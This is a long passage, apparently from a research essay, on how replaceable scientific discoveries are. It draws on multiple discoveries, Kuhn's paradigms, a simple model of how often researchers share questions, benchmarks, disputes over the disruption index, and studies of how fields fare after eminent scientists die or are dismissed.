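At least two of the four, game theory and rational expectations, are frameworks. Many of Niehans's multiples are results that economists reached inside a framework they already shared. In the early 1960s, about half a dozen economists found the "golden rule" of saving, which says that a steadily growing economy has the highest living standard when the interest rate equals the growth rate. Niehans thinks that anyone working on growth theory then was likely to come across it. This is some evidence that frameworks are harder to duplicate, but the cases are few, Niehans chose them himself,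 and his multiples also include marginal utility and general equilibrium (Walras's system of connected markets), which are clearly frameworks.

The length of the neglect matters too. If the annual probability of rediscovery were 2.5%, 78% of ideas would go ten years without being rediscovered, and even at 10% about a third would. Muth's decade of neglect is therefore very weak evidence. Cantillon's case is stronger, because at 2.5% only 8% of ideas would go a century without being rediscovered. But a historian who searches all of economics for neglected ideas will find some that weren't rediscovered just by chance.

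Some of these singletons are also less certain than they seem. Émile Borel wrote about games of strategy in the 1920s, before von Neumann, although he did not prove the general theorem on which von Neumann built the subject. Muth presented an early version of rational expectations at an Econometric Society meeting in Washington in December 1959, where Edwin Mills presented a related approach, "implicit expectations", which most histories of the subject leave out.

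## Posing problems in fields without agreed questions

The economists who found the golden rule of saving already agreed on what kind of model to study and what to ask about it. Agreement like this can lead to duplicates of every type of contribution. Once someone publishes a precise problem that a field cares about, people who have never met will work on it, and sometimes more than one will solve it. Researchers who don't share questions rarely look for the same thing, even if they are just as numerous and able.

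### Before a field has a paradigm

In Thomas Kuhn's account, a field gets its agreed questions from a *paradigm*. *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), describes a paradigm as an achievement impressive enough to attract a lasting group of followers and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems. A *pre-paradigmatic* field doesn't have one yet, and its members disagree about which questions matter, which methods to use and which observations a theory must explain. Before Newton, for example, every writer on optics had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and was fairly free to choose which experiments to discuss. Some researchers consider AI alignment to be pre-paradigmatic.

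Kuhn's main example is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. Some thought attraction was fundamental and explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Others thought electricity was a fluid and studied how it flowed through conductors. Without a shared theory, every fact seemed equally relevant, so Kuhn describes fact-gathering in such fields as nearly random.

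Even so, in the 1740s at least two of these experimenters independently developed the Leyden jar, a glass jar that stores electric charge. Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring at random would have found it, and thinks they found it because they believed electricity was a fluid and tried to bottle it. So even in a field without agreed questions, members of one school can share questions and duplicate each other's work.

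Benjamin Franklin's theory, which explained the Leyden jar, became the first paradigm for electricity. Several people then independently found that electric force weakens with the square of the distance. Joseph Priestley inferred this in 1767, John Robison and Henry Cavendish measured it within a few years without publishing, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published his measurements in 1785. Kuhn remarks in the chapter *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* that Coulomb's result surprised no one, whereas earlier measurements of attraction had been too inconsistent to use. But gravity also weakens with the square of the distance, which made the electrical law easy to guess, so Franklin's theory may not be the only reason several people found it.

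A paradigm also gives researchers confidence that their problems have solutions. Kuhn calls such problems puzzles, and thinks scientists concentrate on the ones they should be able to solve if they are ingenious enough. In the 1740s Leonhard Euler, Alexis Clairaut and Jean d'Alembert each tried to derive the moon's motion from Newton's law of gravity. All three calculated that the moon's orbit should turn only about half as fast as astronomers observed. Clairaut proposed changing the law, then found around 1750 that the fault was in his approximation. All three had made the same mistake because they shared a question and a method.

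### Task uncertainty and mutual dependence

Few fields fall clearly on one side of Kuhn's line. The sociologist Richard Whitley's *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984) compares fields on two scales.

*Task uncertainty* is how unpredictable research is. It has a technical part (whether methods give results that everyone interprets the same way) and a strategic part (whether people agree on which problems matter). Pfeffer (1993), in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, quotes Whitley's remark that a field can standardise its techniques and still dispute the importance of its results. Duplication is most likely when both kinds of uncertainty are low, because researchers then choose the same problem and get the same answer.

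*Mutual dependence* is how much researchers need one another, either to supply results and methods or to accept that a problem is worth solving. It could increase duplication, because researchers who need their colleagues' approval have a reason to choose popular problems. It could also reduce duplication, because researchers who have to combine their results or share a machine usually learn who is doing what and can divide the work.

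### A small model

Suppose that each of *n* researchers picks one of *q* questions at random. Any one colleague has a 1 − 1/*q* chance of picking a different question from a given researcher, so the chance that she shares hers with at least one of the other *n* − 1 is

1 − (1 − 1/*q*)^(*n* − 1).

The table gives the results for 50 researchers.

| | 20 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given researcher shares her question | 92% | 5% |
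| Average number of colleagues on her question | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Questions that somebody is working on | about 18 | about 49 |
| Chance that nobody is on her question if she leaves | 8% | 95% |

The researchers are equally able in both fields, but if one leaves the scattered field, almost certainly no one else there will study her question. The scattered field also covers more than twice as many questions as the other field, although it leaves about 950 unstudied.

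Real researchers favor some questions over others. Suppose half the choices in the scattered field fall on ten popular questions, and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining 990. The average chance of sharing a question then rises from 5% to 47%, and nearly all the overlap is on the popular questions. Choices can be very uneven in practice. In the structural-biology data Clancy describes, the busiest group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

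The model also counts researchers who share a question, even if they don't reach the same result. If each colleague on the same question has only a 10% chance of independently reaching the same result, the chance of a duplicate is 22% with 20 questions and 0.5% with 1,000. The ratio between the two fields is then more than 40 to 1, which is larger than before.

The calculation also leaves out the fact that researchers talk to each other and form teams. If the 50 people on 20 questions worked in ten teams of five, a team would have a 37% chance of sharing its question with another team. A field can also have few duplicates because it is small. With 2,000 researchers instead of 50, each would have an 86% chance of working on the same question as someone else, even with 1,000 questions.

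### What studies of consensus have measured

Sociologists have measured how much researchers within a field agree, but not whether agreement leads to duplication. Pfeffer describes a survey in which Janice Lodahl and Gerald Gordon asked academics in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science to rank seven fields by their consensus on laws, theory and methods. The respondents largely agreed on the order, and social scientists reported less agreement about what to teach. Later researchers built a scale from less subjective measures, including the length of dissertations and the longest chain of prerequisite courses. The scale correlated above 0.8 with the survey results.

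Journal acceptance rates differ in the same direction. The sociologist Lowell Hargens found in 1988 that journals in the physical and biological sciences typically accepted 60% or more of the papers they received, while those in anthropology, sociology, psychology and political science typically accepted 20% or fewer. A shortage of space didn't explain this, because a journal's rejection rate hardly changed when the number of submissions did. Hargens's earlier book *Patterns of scientific research* compared three fields on how routine their research was, which is close to the reverse of Whitley's task uncertainty.

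Pfeffer's table of what consensus affects has 14 entries, from pay to the turnover of department heads, but doesn't include duplication. Two of the listed effects could make a simple count of duplicated work misleading, because they would hide some of the duplication that agreement causes. Researchers in high-consensus fields are more likely to work in groups, which reduces the number of independent attempts. They also publish faster, which leaves rivals less time to finish before hearing of the result.

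Hagstrom's survey covered mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, which all had well-established questions by 1966, so it provides no evidence about fields without agreed questions. Painter and colleagues tracked new words in evolutionary medicine, a younger field, but had no older field for comparison.

Zhong and colleagues' comparison of machine-learning papers seems to support the model until the size of each area is taken into account. In automated research, probably the youngest of their four areas, 19% of papers shared a problem with another paper, compared with 28% in machine-learning systems. But the systems area had more than four times as many papers. By the formula above, its 28% implies about 16,000 equally popular problems. If the automated-research papers had been spread over that many problems, only about 7% would have had a match. So the younger area may be more concentrated,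 although it may also just cover a narrower subject.

No study seems to have measured duplication in the same field before and after its researchers agreed on which questions to ask. The mechanism is plausible and the cases fit it, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

### Hilbert's problems

The precise statement of a problem can be hard to replace even when its solution is not. Suppose an unposed problem has a 2% chance each year of occurring to someone, and a posed problem has a 10% chance each year of being solved. Losing the person who posed the problem would delay its solution by an average of 50 years, compared with an average of ten years for losing the person who solved it.

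David Hilbert's list of 23 mathematical problems is a natural test. He presented ten of them to a congress of mathematicians in Paris in 1900 and published the full list soon afterwards. At least two were solved independently by two people. In 1934 Aleksandr Gelfond in Moscow and Theodor Schneider in Germany each solved the seventh, proving that numbers such as 2 to the power √2 are not solutions of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. In the mid-1950s Ennio De Giorgi in Italy and John Nash in the United States separately supplied the missing step for the nineteenth, on whether the solutions of certain minimisation problems are always smooth.

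Hilbert's list gave mathematicians shared targets, but duplicate solutions came only when the methods were good enough, 34 years after he spoke in one case and more than half a century after in the other. The solvers in these two cases look replaceable, but other problems on the list, such as the thirteenth, have no well-known second solver.

Hilbert himself is harder to judge because he wasn't the first to state several of the problems. The continuum hypothesis, on the sizes of infinite sets, was Georg Cantor's, and the Riemann hypothesis was already 41 years old. The third problem asks, roughly, whether any two pyramids of equal volume can be cut into matching pieces. Max Dehn proved in 1900 that some can't. But in the 1880s Władysław Kretkowski had offered a prize in Kraków for solving nearly the same problem, and Ludwik Birkenmajer had won it with a solution that mathematicians elsewhere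 didn't know about.

Two people therefore posed the third problem and two solved it, but only Hilbert's version attracted international attention. Posing a problem seems to involve both stating the question and persuading capable people to work on it. The Kraków prize shows that somebody else could state the question. Hilbert's reputation made his persuasion much harder to duplicate, though we can't tell how much later the solutions would have come without his list.

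### A benchmark and a prize

Benchmarks let a whole field adopt the same problem. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a history and textbook of machine learning, traces the practice to a collection of datasets that David Aha, then a graduate student, put online in the late 1980s. Researchers fit their models to one part of a dataset and compare them on another.

The best-known case is ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released in 2009. An annual competition used it from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the start of machine learning's shift to deep learning to that win. Without AlexNet's creators, somebody else would probably have tried a similar network on ImageNet fairly soon, since a Swiss group had won a traffic-sign competition with one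 in 2011, also trained on graphics processors.

It is less clear whether ImageNet's creators were as replaceable. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without academic benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, and might not have done so even by then. He argues that many researchers looked down on neural networks until they saw striking results on a test they all understood. But he is imagining a field without any such benchmarks. If ImageNet alone had been missing, the delay would probably have been shorter, because researchers would still have had smaller image competitions and neural networks were already beating older methods at speech recognition.

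The Netflix Prize produced an even closer race. In 2006 the company offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. In 2009 two teams finished with the same improvement, 10.06%, and the one that had submitted 20 minutes earlier won. The teams weren't fully independent, because the winners of earlier progress prizes had to publish their methods. Still, if the winning team had dropped out, Netflix would have had an equally accurate system the same day. No other company could have set exactly this problem, since the ratings belonged to Netflix.

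Netflix never used the full system that won the Netflix Prize, because it judged that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. Someone who poses a problem can therefore direct thousands of people towards an answer that turns out to have little value. The problem may be a poor one even if the person who posed it would have been hard to replace.

Benchmarks may also narrow the range of methods researchers try. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) discusses an argument by Bernard Koch and David Peterson that when researchers can publish in the best venues only by beating the top score, their safest choice is to make small improvements to proven methods. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks for the rapid decline of several other approaches after about 2014. Some of those approaches may have declined because they worked less well. But if the argument is even partly right, a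 shared benchmark increases duplicated work on popular techniques and leaves fewer people to discover unpopular ones.

### Hidden repeats and unwanted results

A field without agreed questions may contain many duplicates that nobody notices, because its members describe the same thing in different words. The writers on optics whom Kuhn describes each started again from the foundations, so they must have repeated much of one another's groundwork. Kuhn thinks one benefit of a paradigm is that it ends this restating of fundamentals. Agreeing on questions may therefore reduce duplicated groundwork while increasing the number of people who solve the same puzzle.

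In the model, different vocabularies could hide much of the duplication. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the scattered field are really 100 questions, each with ten names. Someone who matched researchers by the names they used would find that 5% shared a question, when 39% actually did.

Departments can separate people in the same way. Whitley distinguished the intellectual organisation of science from its social organisation. Hjørland (2007), in *Social organization of knowledge*, notes that chemists often divide themselves by area of application and typically not by the periodic table. Two groups can therefore study the same thing in different departments and read different journals. In 1994 a medical researcher published a method for finding the area under a blood-sugar curve and named it after herself, although it was the trapezium rule, which is in most calculus textbooks.

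Another objection is that a result may have only one discoverer because hardly anyone else would want it, so a unique result can still make almost no difference to anyone. For example, the early natural histories that Kuhn describes recorded the warmth of dung heaps alongside facts about heat that later proved important.

A discoverer's contribution is the result's yearly value multiplied by how many years sooner it arrives because of their work. If a finding is worth 1 unit a year and would otherwise have come 40 years later, its discoverer adds 40 units. If another is worth 100 units a year and a rival would have published it four months later, its discoverer adds about 33. A researcher who moves to an empty topic only to avoid being scooped may find results that would otherwise have come much later but are worth far less each year.

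In structural biology, where more teams work on the proteins that look important, a lack of rivals is some evidence that a protein is unimportant. This inference is weaker in a pre-paradigmatic field, where researchers don't agree on what would be valuable, so they may neglect good questions as well as bad ones.

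## Small teams and disruptive papers

We can't count how many other people would have come up with a new question or framework, so a sign of replaceability that we could calculate for any published paper would be useful. Research on team size seems to offer one. If small teams disrupt science more than large ones, and disruptive work is original, then their work should be hard to replace. Conceptual work would look especially hard to replace, because people often do it alone or in pairs.

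### The disruption index

The *disruption index* scores a paper by how later papers cite it. *In search of innovative potential*, an article on measuring such research, traces it to an index that Funk and Owen-Smith designed for patents. The formula is

D = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ).

- *n*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- *n*ⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
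- *n*ₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

D runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that 90 later papers cite a paper without its references, 10 cite it with them, and 100 cite only the references. Its score is (90 − 10)/200 = 0.40. A high score means that most authors who cite the paper don't also cite the work it built on. Researchers call papers with high scores disruptive and those with negative scores developing. Most papers score close to zero because *n*ₖ, the number of later papers that cite only the references, is usually much larger than the other two counts.

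*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) illustrates the difference with two physics papers that had similar numbers of citations. Per Bak and colleagues proposed a theory of how some systems, such as sandpiles, reach the point of collapse on their own. Most later authors cite their paper without citing its references. Wolfgang Ketterle's team cooled a gas of sodium until its atoms behaved as one, a state called a Bose–Einstein condensate. Later authors almost always cite that team's paper together with earlier work.

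### The fall in disruption as teams grow

The final version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2019, covered more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. According to AcaWiki's summary of that version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, disruption fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software as teams grew from one member to 50. Percentiles measure rank, and so many papers score close to zero that a large fall in rank can be a small fall in D.

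The difference also appears among the most disruptive papers. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption.

Large teams may do different kinds of research, so Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same author had written in teams of different sizes, and controlled for topic using a hundred variables calculated from titles and abstracts. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size on disruption remained. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) lists 13 checks from the 2019 paper, including the removal of self-citations and a separate analysis of 877 Nobel Prize-winning papers.

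### Whether the fall is real

Other researchers can easily reproduce the raw pattern. *SciSciNet*, a public database of research records, shows it across 48.6 million publications. The dispute is over its cause.

Missing data are one possible cause. If a database has no references for a paper, *n*ⱼ and *n*ₖ are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Wu's group leaves out papers with no recorded references, but this doesn't correct for incomplete lists. Huang and Xie (2026) add in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that very short reference lists often belong to editorials and comments. Single-author papers also tend to have short lists, so some apparently disruptive solo work may not be research.

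The result also depends on how many years of citations are counted. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli found that larger teams were slightly *more* disruptive after controlling for the numbers of references and citations, but they counted only five years of citations. Lin, Li and Wu reproduced this result and found that it reversed when they counted citations for ten years or more. They think small teams' papers take longer to get noticed.

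Huang and Xie's main objection is that larger teams cite more references, which would lower their scores even if their work were just as disruptive. Each extra reference gives later papers another chance to cite both the original paper and something it built on, which moves them from *n*ᵢ to *n*ⱼ. It also adds to *n*ₖ. To correct for this, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size, even when they counted 30 years of citations.

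Deleting references may have introduced its own bias. Suppose a paper has 40 references and builds mainly on one of them. If we keep ten at random, there is a 75% chance of losing that one, and with it most of the evidence that the paper was developing earlier work. A solo paper that had only ten references loses none of them. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which references remain, and don't claim to have found a causal effect.

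They also propose a new index, 1D, which is the average of D calculated against one reference at a time. By this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. 1D is also much better than D at separating prize-winning papers from ordinary ones.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that 1D gives high scores to highly cited papers whether or not they are disruptive. If a paper has *N* citations and one of its references has *C*, its score against that reference is at least 1 − 2*C*/*N*. A paper with 1,000 citations therefore scores at least 0.9 against a reference with 50, even if everyone who cites the reference also cites the paper. Of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, 107 had a negative D, and all but one of those had a positive 1D. Larger teams' papers also receive more citations on average, which could explain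 some of the rise in 1D with team size.

Lin and colleagues then compared papers with equally long reference lists, using 9.4 million journal articles. Papers by teams were still more likely than papers by solo authors to be in the bottom 5% for D. This comparison is fairer because it doesn't require deleting anything, but it covers only the developing end of the scale. Large teams could be more likely to write strongly developing papers even if small teams were no more likely to write strongly disruptive ones. So large teams seem likely to do more developing work, but it is much less certain that small teams do more disruptive work.

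### How a twin changes the score

Whatever the truth about team size, D is a poor guide to replaceability because it can fall sharply when a discovery is a multiple. Take the paper that scored 0.40, and suppose that another team made the same discovery at the same time. If the paper cites its twin, the twin becomes one of its references. Suppose also that 60 of the 90 later papers that counted towards *n*ᵢ cite both discoveries. Those 60 now count towards *n*ⱼ, and if *n*ₖ stays at 100,

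D = (30 − 70)/200 = −0.20.

In practice *n*ₖ would also rise, because it would now include papers that cite only the twin. With 40 such papers, D would be about −0.17. Either way, adding one reference changes the paper's classification from disruptive to developing, although the discovery is the same.

In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Munjung Kim, Sadamori Kojaku and Yong-Yeol Ahn show that this has happened to some very famous papers. The table gives the D scores of some of these papers with and without the citation to the related paper.

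| Discovery | Paper | D without that citation | Actual D |
|---|---|---|---|
| How particles get their mass | Higgs, 1964 | 0.28 | −0.27 |
| An enzyme that copies RNA into DNA | Baltimore, 1970 | 0.43 | −0.45 |
| The same enzyme | Temin and Mizutani, 1970 | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| The weakening of the strong nuclear force at short distances | Gross and Wilczek, 1973 | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| The same weakening | Politzer, 1973 | 0.15 | −0.18 |
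| A practical way to calculate the properties of materials | Kohn and Sham, 1965 | 0.96 | −0.22 |

François Englert and Robert Brout published the same mechanism as Peter Higgs a few weeks before him. Higgs cited them, but they didn't cite him, and their paper has a D of 0.15. By this index, one discovery is disruptive in one paper and developing in the other, although each made the other replaceable. (The last row of the table is not an independent duplicate, because Kohn was also an author of the earlier paper.)

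A close race may also partly explain the low score of Ketterle's condensate paper, the standard example of developing work. A group in Colorado had made a condensate from rubidium about four months earlier. Lin and colleagues give Ketterle's paper a D of −0.55 overall and −0.59 against the Colorado paper alone. This wasn't quite a multiple in Merton's sense, since Ketterle's team knew about the rubidium condensate before finishing its own. But if the Colorado group had failed, physicists would probably still have had a condensate within months.

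### A measure that can find twins

Kim and colleagues designed a measure that depends much less on any single citation. Their program follows many random paths through the citation network, each time moving from a paper to one of its references. From these paths it learns two lists of numbers, or vectors, for every paper. The *past vector* represents what the paper built on, and the *future vector* represents how later papers use it. The measure is

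Δ = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. It is small if the papers that build on a discovery still rely on the same earlier work, and larger if they have moved away from it.

Kim and colleagues compared D with Δ on 302 Nobel Prize-winning papers and 278 papers that the American Physical Society had named as milestones. The ten papers on which the two measures differed most all had a high Δ and a low D, and all ten were part of what they call simultaneous disruptions. Some of these were true multiples, like the discovery of the J/psi particle, but others were not. Two papers reported the same experiment, and Steven Weinberg's 1967 theory of electrons and related particles had a low D because he cited a paper that Sheldon Glashow had published six years earlier.

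Disruptive work isn't always hard to replace. Both J/psi papers are in the top 7% for Δ, yet either team would have found the particle without the other. The ten papers can't show how often landmark discoveries are made independently by more than one team, because they were chosen for having measures that disagree.

Kim and colleagues also used the future vectors to search for twins, since later authors should use two papers on the same discovery in much the same way. Among 332,518 physics papers, they found 18,417 pairs from the same year with closely matching future vectors. They checked the 80 papers in these pairs that had more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 had an independent counterpart, 30 were parts of one team's work, and 16 were neither. The 34 are 43% of highly cited papers that already had a close match, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many highly cited physics papers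 are multiples.

The twins were much less alike in what they cited. The two papers were also each other's closest match by past vector in only 36% of the simultaneous pairs. Kim and colleagues suggest that authors cite many papers just for background, and that different authors choose different ones.

### Displacing the same reference

*Is Science Inevitable?* also relies on D for its claim that breakthroughs usually come in multiples. Li, Lin and Wu selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. They treated papers with the same most-cited reference as versions of the same breakthrough.

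They reason that a paper's most-cited reference typically receives about 40% of all the citations to its references, so a paper can get a high D only if it draws later citations away from that reference. In one of their examples, which is a true multiple, Turing and Church both displaced Gödel's 1931 paper on the limits of formal proof. In another, Watson and Crick displaced an incorrect model of DNA, as did Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but the two pairs weren't independent because Watson and Crick had used Franklin's x-ray data.

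This criterion is loose. For example, simulated annealing, one of the breakthroughs that Li, Lin and Wu discuss, is a method for finding good solutions to hard optimisation problems. It was introduced in a 1983 paper whose most-cited reference is a 1953 paper on simulating the behaviour of molecules. A statistician who turned the 1953 method into a better way of drawing random samples could displace the same paper without having discovered simulated annealing. The criterion also doesn't test whether the later authors had read the earlier breakthrough, which could have been published decades before their own work.

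To support the criterion, Li, Lin and Wu show that highly disruptive papers share at least one of 292 field labels with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for papers with random labels. But a label such as "molecular biology" covers very many different discoveries, and if the labels are accurate, 38% of the papers are not in the same field as the reference they displaced.

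The criterion also misses many real multiples. Papers that cite a twin tend to have a low D, so requiring a D above 0.2 would exclude every paper in the table above. Twins that cite different background work may also have different most-cited references.

Even if we accept the criterion, the numbers don't show that most breakthroughs are multiples. Li, Lin and Wu identified 624 multiples with the help of a language model. If these all came from the 12,564 papers and averaged 2.6 papers each, matching the average number of discoverers in Merton's multiples, they would include about 13% of the papers. If they averaged five papers each, they would include about a quarter.

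Li, Lin and Wu found that four datasets have longer tails than the Poisson model predicts: their own, Merton's, 1,434 multiples that Simonton gathered, and 880 from the Protein Data Bank. They conclude that discoveries are inevitable, as Merton argued, but that his mathematics was wrong.

The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a few results can attract many discoverers while most attract one or none. The tail in Li, Lin and Wu's data could also come from their criterion for identifying multiples. A few papers are the most-cited reference of very many others, so they would produce large "multiples" even if the papers that displaced them had little in common.

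### What bears on replaceability

The disruption index, D, depends on how later authors cite a paper, so it is only loosely connected to replaceability, which depends on who else would have reached the result. A paper with a high D is unlikely to cite a twin that later authors usually cite alongside it, but it may have a twin that it doesn't cite, as Englert and Brout's paper does.

Wu and colleagues also found, perhaps more relevantly, that small teams tend to build on older papers with fewer citations, while large teams tend to build on recent, popular ones. Someone who starts from a little-read paper probably has fewer rivals, just as structural biologists face fewer races over proteins that few earlier papers had mentioned. This is some reason to expect that small teams' work is duplicated less often, whatever its D.

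Team size can affect replaceability in other ways. Some large teams have equipment that nobody else has, so replacing their results could take many years. Other large teams are duplicated on purpose. The physics laboratory CERN built two large general-purpose detectors, partly so that each team could check the other's results. In July 2012 both teams, with about 3,000 members each, announced on the same day that they had found the particle that Higgs's theory predicted.

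A direct test would compare how often small and large teams end up in races. Researchers could do this for proteins because the Protein Data Bank lists each structure's authors, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would still cover only empirical findings, although the argument from team size would matter most for conceptual work.

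## What happens to a field when a scientist is lost

Scientists sometimes die in mid-career, governments dismiss them, and wars cut them off from colleagues abroad. Economists have used such events to study how the people and topics left behind fare without them, which we can't learn from a paper's citations.

Most of these studies use *difference-in-differences*, which compares how a group changed after a loss with how a similar group without one changed over the same period. Suppose the coauthors of a scientist who dies go from 10 papers a year to 8, while similar researchers whose coauthor lives go from 10 to 9. Without the death, we would have expected the first group to publish 9 papers, so the death reduced their output by one paper in nine, or 11%. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the death. That kind of assumption is easier to believe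 for sudden deaths than for retirements, because scientists often retire when their research is already slowing down.

### Coauthors of eminent life scientists

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly at 67 or younger while still doing research. It tracked 5,267 of their coauthors at US medical schools and matched 96% of them with someone who had a similar career and whose own eminent coauthor was still alive. To allow for quality, it gave more weight to papers in highly cited journals.

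By this measure, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% after the death. Part of the fall was the loss of papers they would have written with the star, but their output with other people also fell by about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and output did not recover. When the economists repeated the analysis with made-up dates of death for the matched group, they found no effect, as expected.

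On average, the coauthors had last published with the star nine years before the death. Those who had written ten or more papers with the star didn't lose significantly more than the rest, and neither did those who had published with the star in the three years before the death. These findings count against the obvious explanation that the coauthors missed a partner with skills they lacked.

The evidence for gatekeeping is also weak. The loss was no worse when the star had sat on a funding panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, though it should have been if eminent scientists mainly help their friends get grants. Former trainees of the star didn't suffer more than other coauthors either. Azoulay and colleagues couldn't test whether stars had recommended their coauthors to journal editors, so some gatekeeping remains possible.

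Working on the same subject as the star mattered most. The estimates imply that output fell by about 17% among the quarter of coauthors whose keywords overlapped most with the star's, and by about 6% among the others. The loss also seems to have been greater when the star's work was highly cited (11% against 3%, although this difference could be due to chance). It was not clearly greater when the star was very well funded. The economists conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

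That is probably right, but keyword overlap measures it only indirectly. If a topic became less fashionable after losing its best-known researcher, everyone working on it might have had more trouble publishing in leading journals, even if they had as many ideas as before. Even if the coauthors did run short of ideas, people elsewhere may have had the same ideas as the star.

### Newcomers to the star's subfield

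Coauthors are only a small part of a field, so *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at everyone who published on the same subjects as 452 eminent life scientists who died, some suddenly and some after a long illness.

The economists defined each subfield as a paper that the star had led in the last five years of life, together with the articles that PubMed listed as most similar to it in wording and keywords. For example, the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, led 12 papers in that time and so has 12 subfields. One of them, on how yeast forms spores, contains 72 related articles. The economists compared the 3,076 subfields of stars who had died with 31,142 subfields of scientists who were still alive.

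After a star's death, former collaborators published 21% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 9% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death, so the total rose by about 5%, though this rise could be due to chance. The next table breaks down the papers by people who had never worked with the star. Its percentages are converted from the study's estimates.

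| Papers by non-collaborators | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| All papers | +9% |
| Papers in the least-cited quarter of biomedical research | −3% |
| Papers in the most-cited 1% | +38% |
| Papers citing earlier work in the subfield | −2% |
| Papers citing none of it | +14% |

The two small declines could easily be due to chance. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. They worked on topics close to the star's but drew on ideas from other literatures, and some of their papers became very influential.

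Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in the subfield. Few of the stars could have kept them out directly, since only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH funding panel in their last five years, and only another three had edited a journal. Outsiders' output rose by 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median, but by only 4% after the death of one with fewer. This comparison is weaker than the main one, because subfields with very eminent stars may differ in other ways.

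Agreement within a subfield may also have discouraged newcomers. After the loss of a more eminent star, non-collaborators' output rose by 22% in subfields whose papers were less alike and by 7% in those whose papers were more alike. The economists don't regard this difference as statistically reliable. If it is real, it complicates the earlier argument that researchers are easier to replace in fields where people agree on the questions. Such fields may have more people ready to take over a question, but fewer who would bring a different approach from elsewhere.

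The newcomers' total output did not increase. Their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written on other subjects, so the subfield's apparent recovery is partly a loss to other subfields.

### Professors dismissed in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most German professors. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the dismissals to study what happened to doctoral students in mathematics.

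Forty-one of the 224 mathematics professors at German universities had lost their posts by the end of 1934. They were 18% of the total but had produced 47% of the professors' recent publications, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors, and at a banquet in 1934 Hilbert told the Nazi education minister that there was really no mathematics there any more. Fifteen of the 33 departments lost nobody.

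Waldinger followed 690 students who received their doctorates between 1923 and 1938. He measured the quality of each department by its professors' citations. He estimated that a fall of one standard deviation in quality reduced a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a leading journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points. These effects are large, since only 24% of all the students published in a leading journal and 19% became full professors.

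Established scientists coped much better. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, found that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts didn't become less productive when they lost colleagues in the same department, even very good ones. This agrees with *Superstar Extinction*, in which coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more productivity than those elsewhere.

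Losing a coauthor may have had a different effect from losing a local colleague. A 2009 working-paper version of *Peer Effects in Science* estimated that losing an average coauthor reduced output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. I would put less weight on these figures because the published paper's abstract reports only the result for local colleagues. Another early version plausibly attributes the contrast between students and professors to young researchers not yet having a professional network outside their university.

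Dismissal is weaker evidence than death about whether a scientist's research is replaceable, because a dismissed scientist can keep working. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated, and many found posts abroad. John von Neumann and Richard Courant were lost to Germany, but they could still prove the theorems they would have proved there. Waldinger's results are therefore about the value of supervision and colleagues. They suggest that a professor can be hard to replace as a teacher even if somebody else would soon have proved the same theorems.

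### Inventors, and scientists cut off by war

In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell linked patents to tax records to study ordinary US inventors as well as eminent ones. Eight years after an inventor's early death, surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than comparable inventors and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams. The economists think the survivors lost something specific to the partnership that had grown more valuable the longer they worked together.

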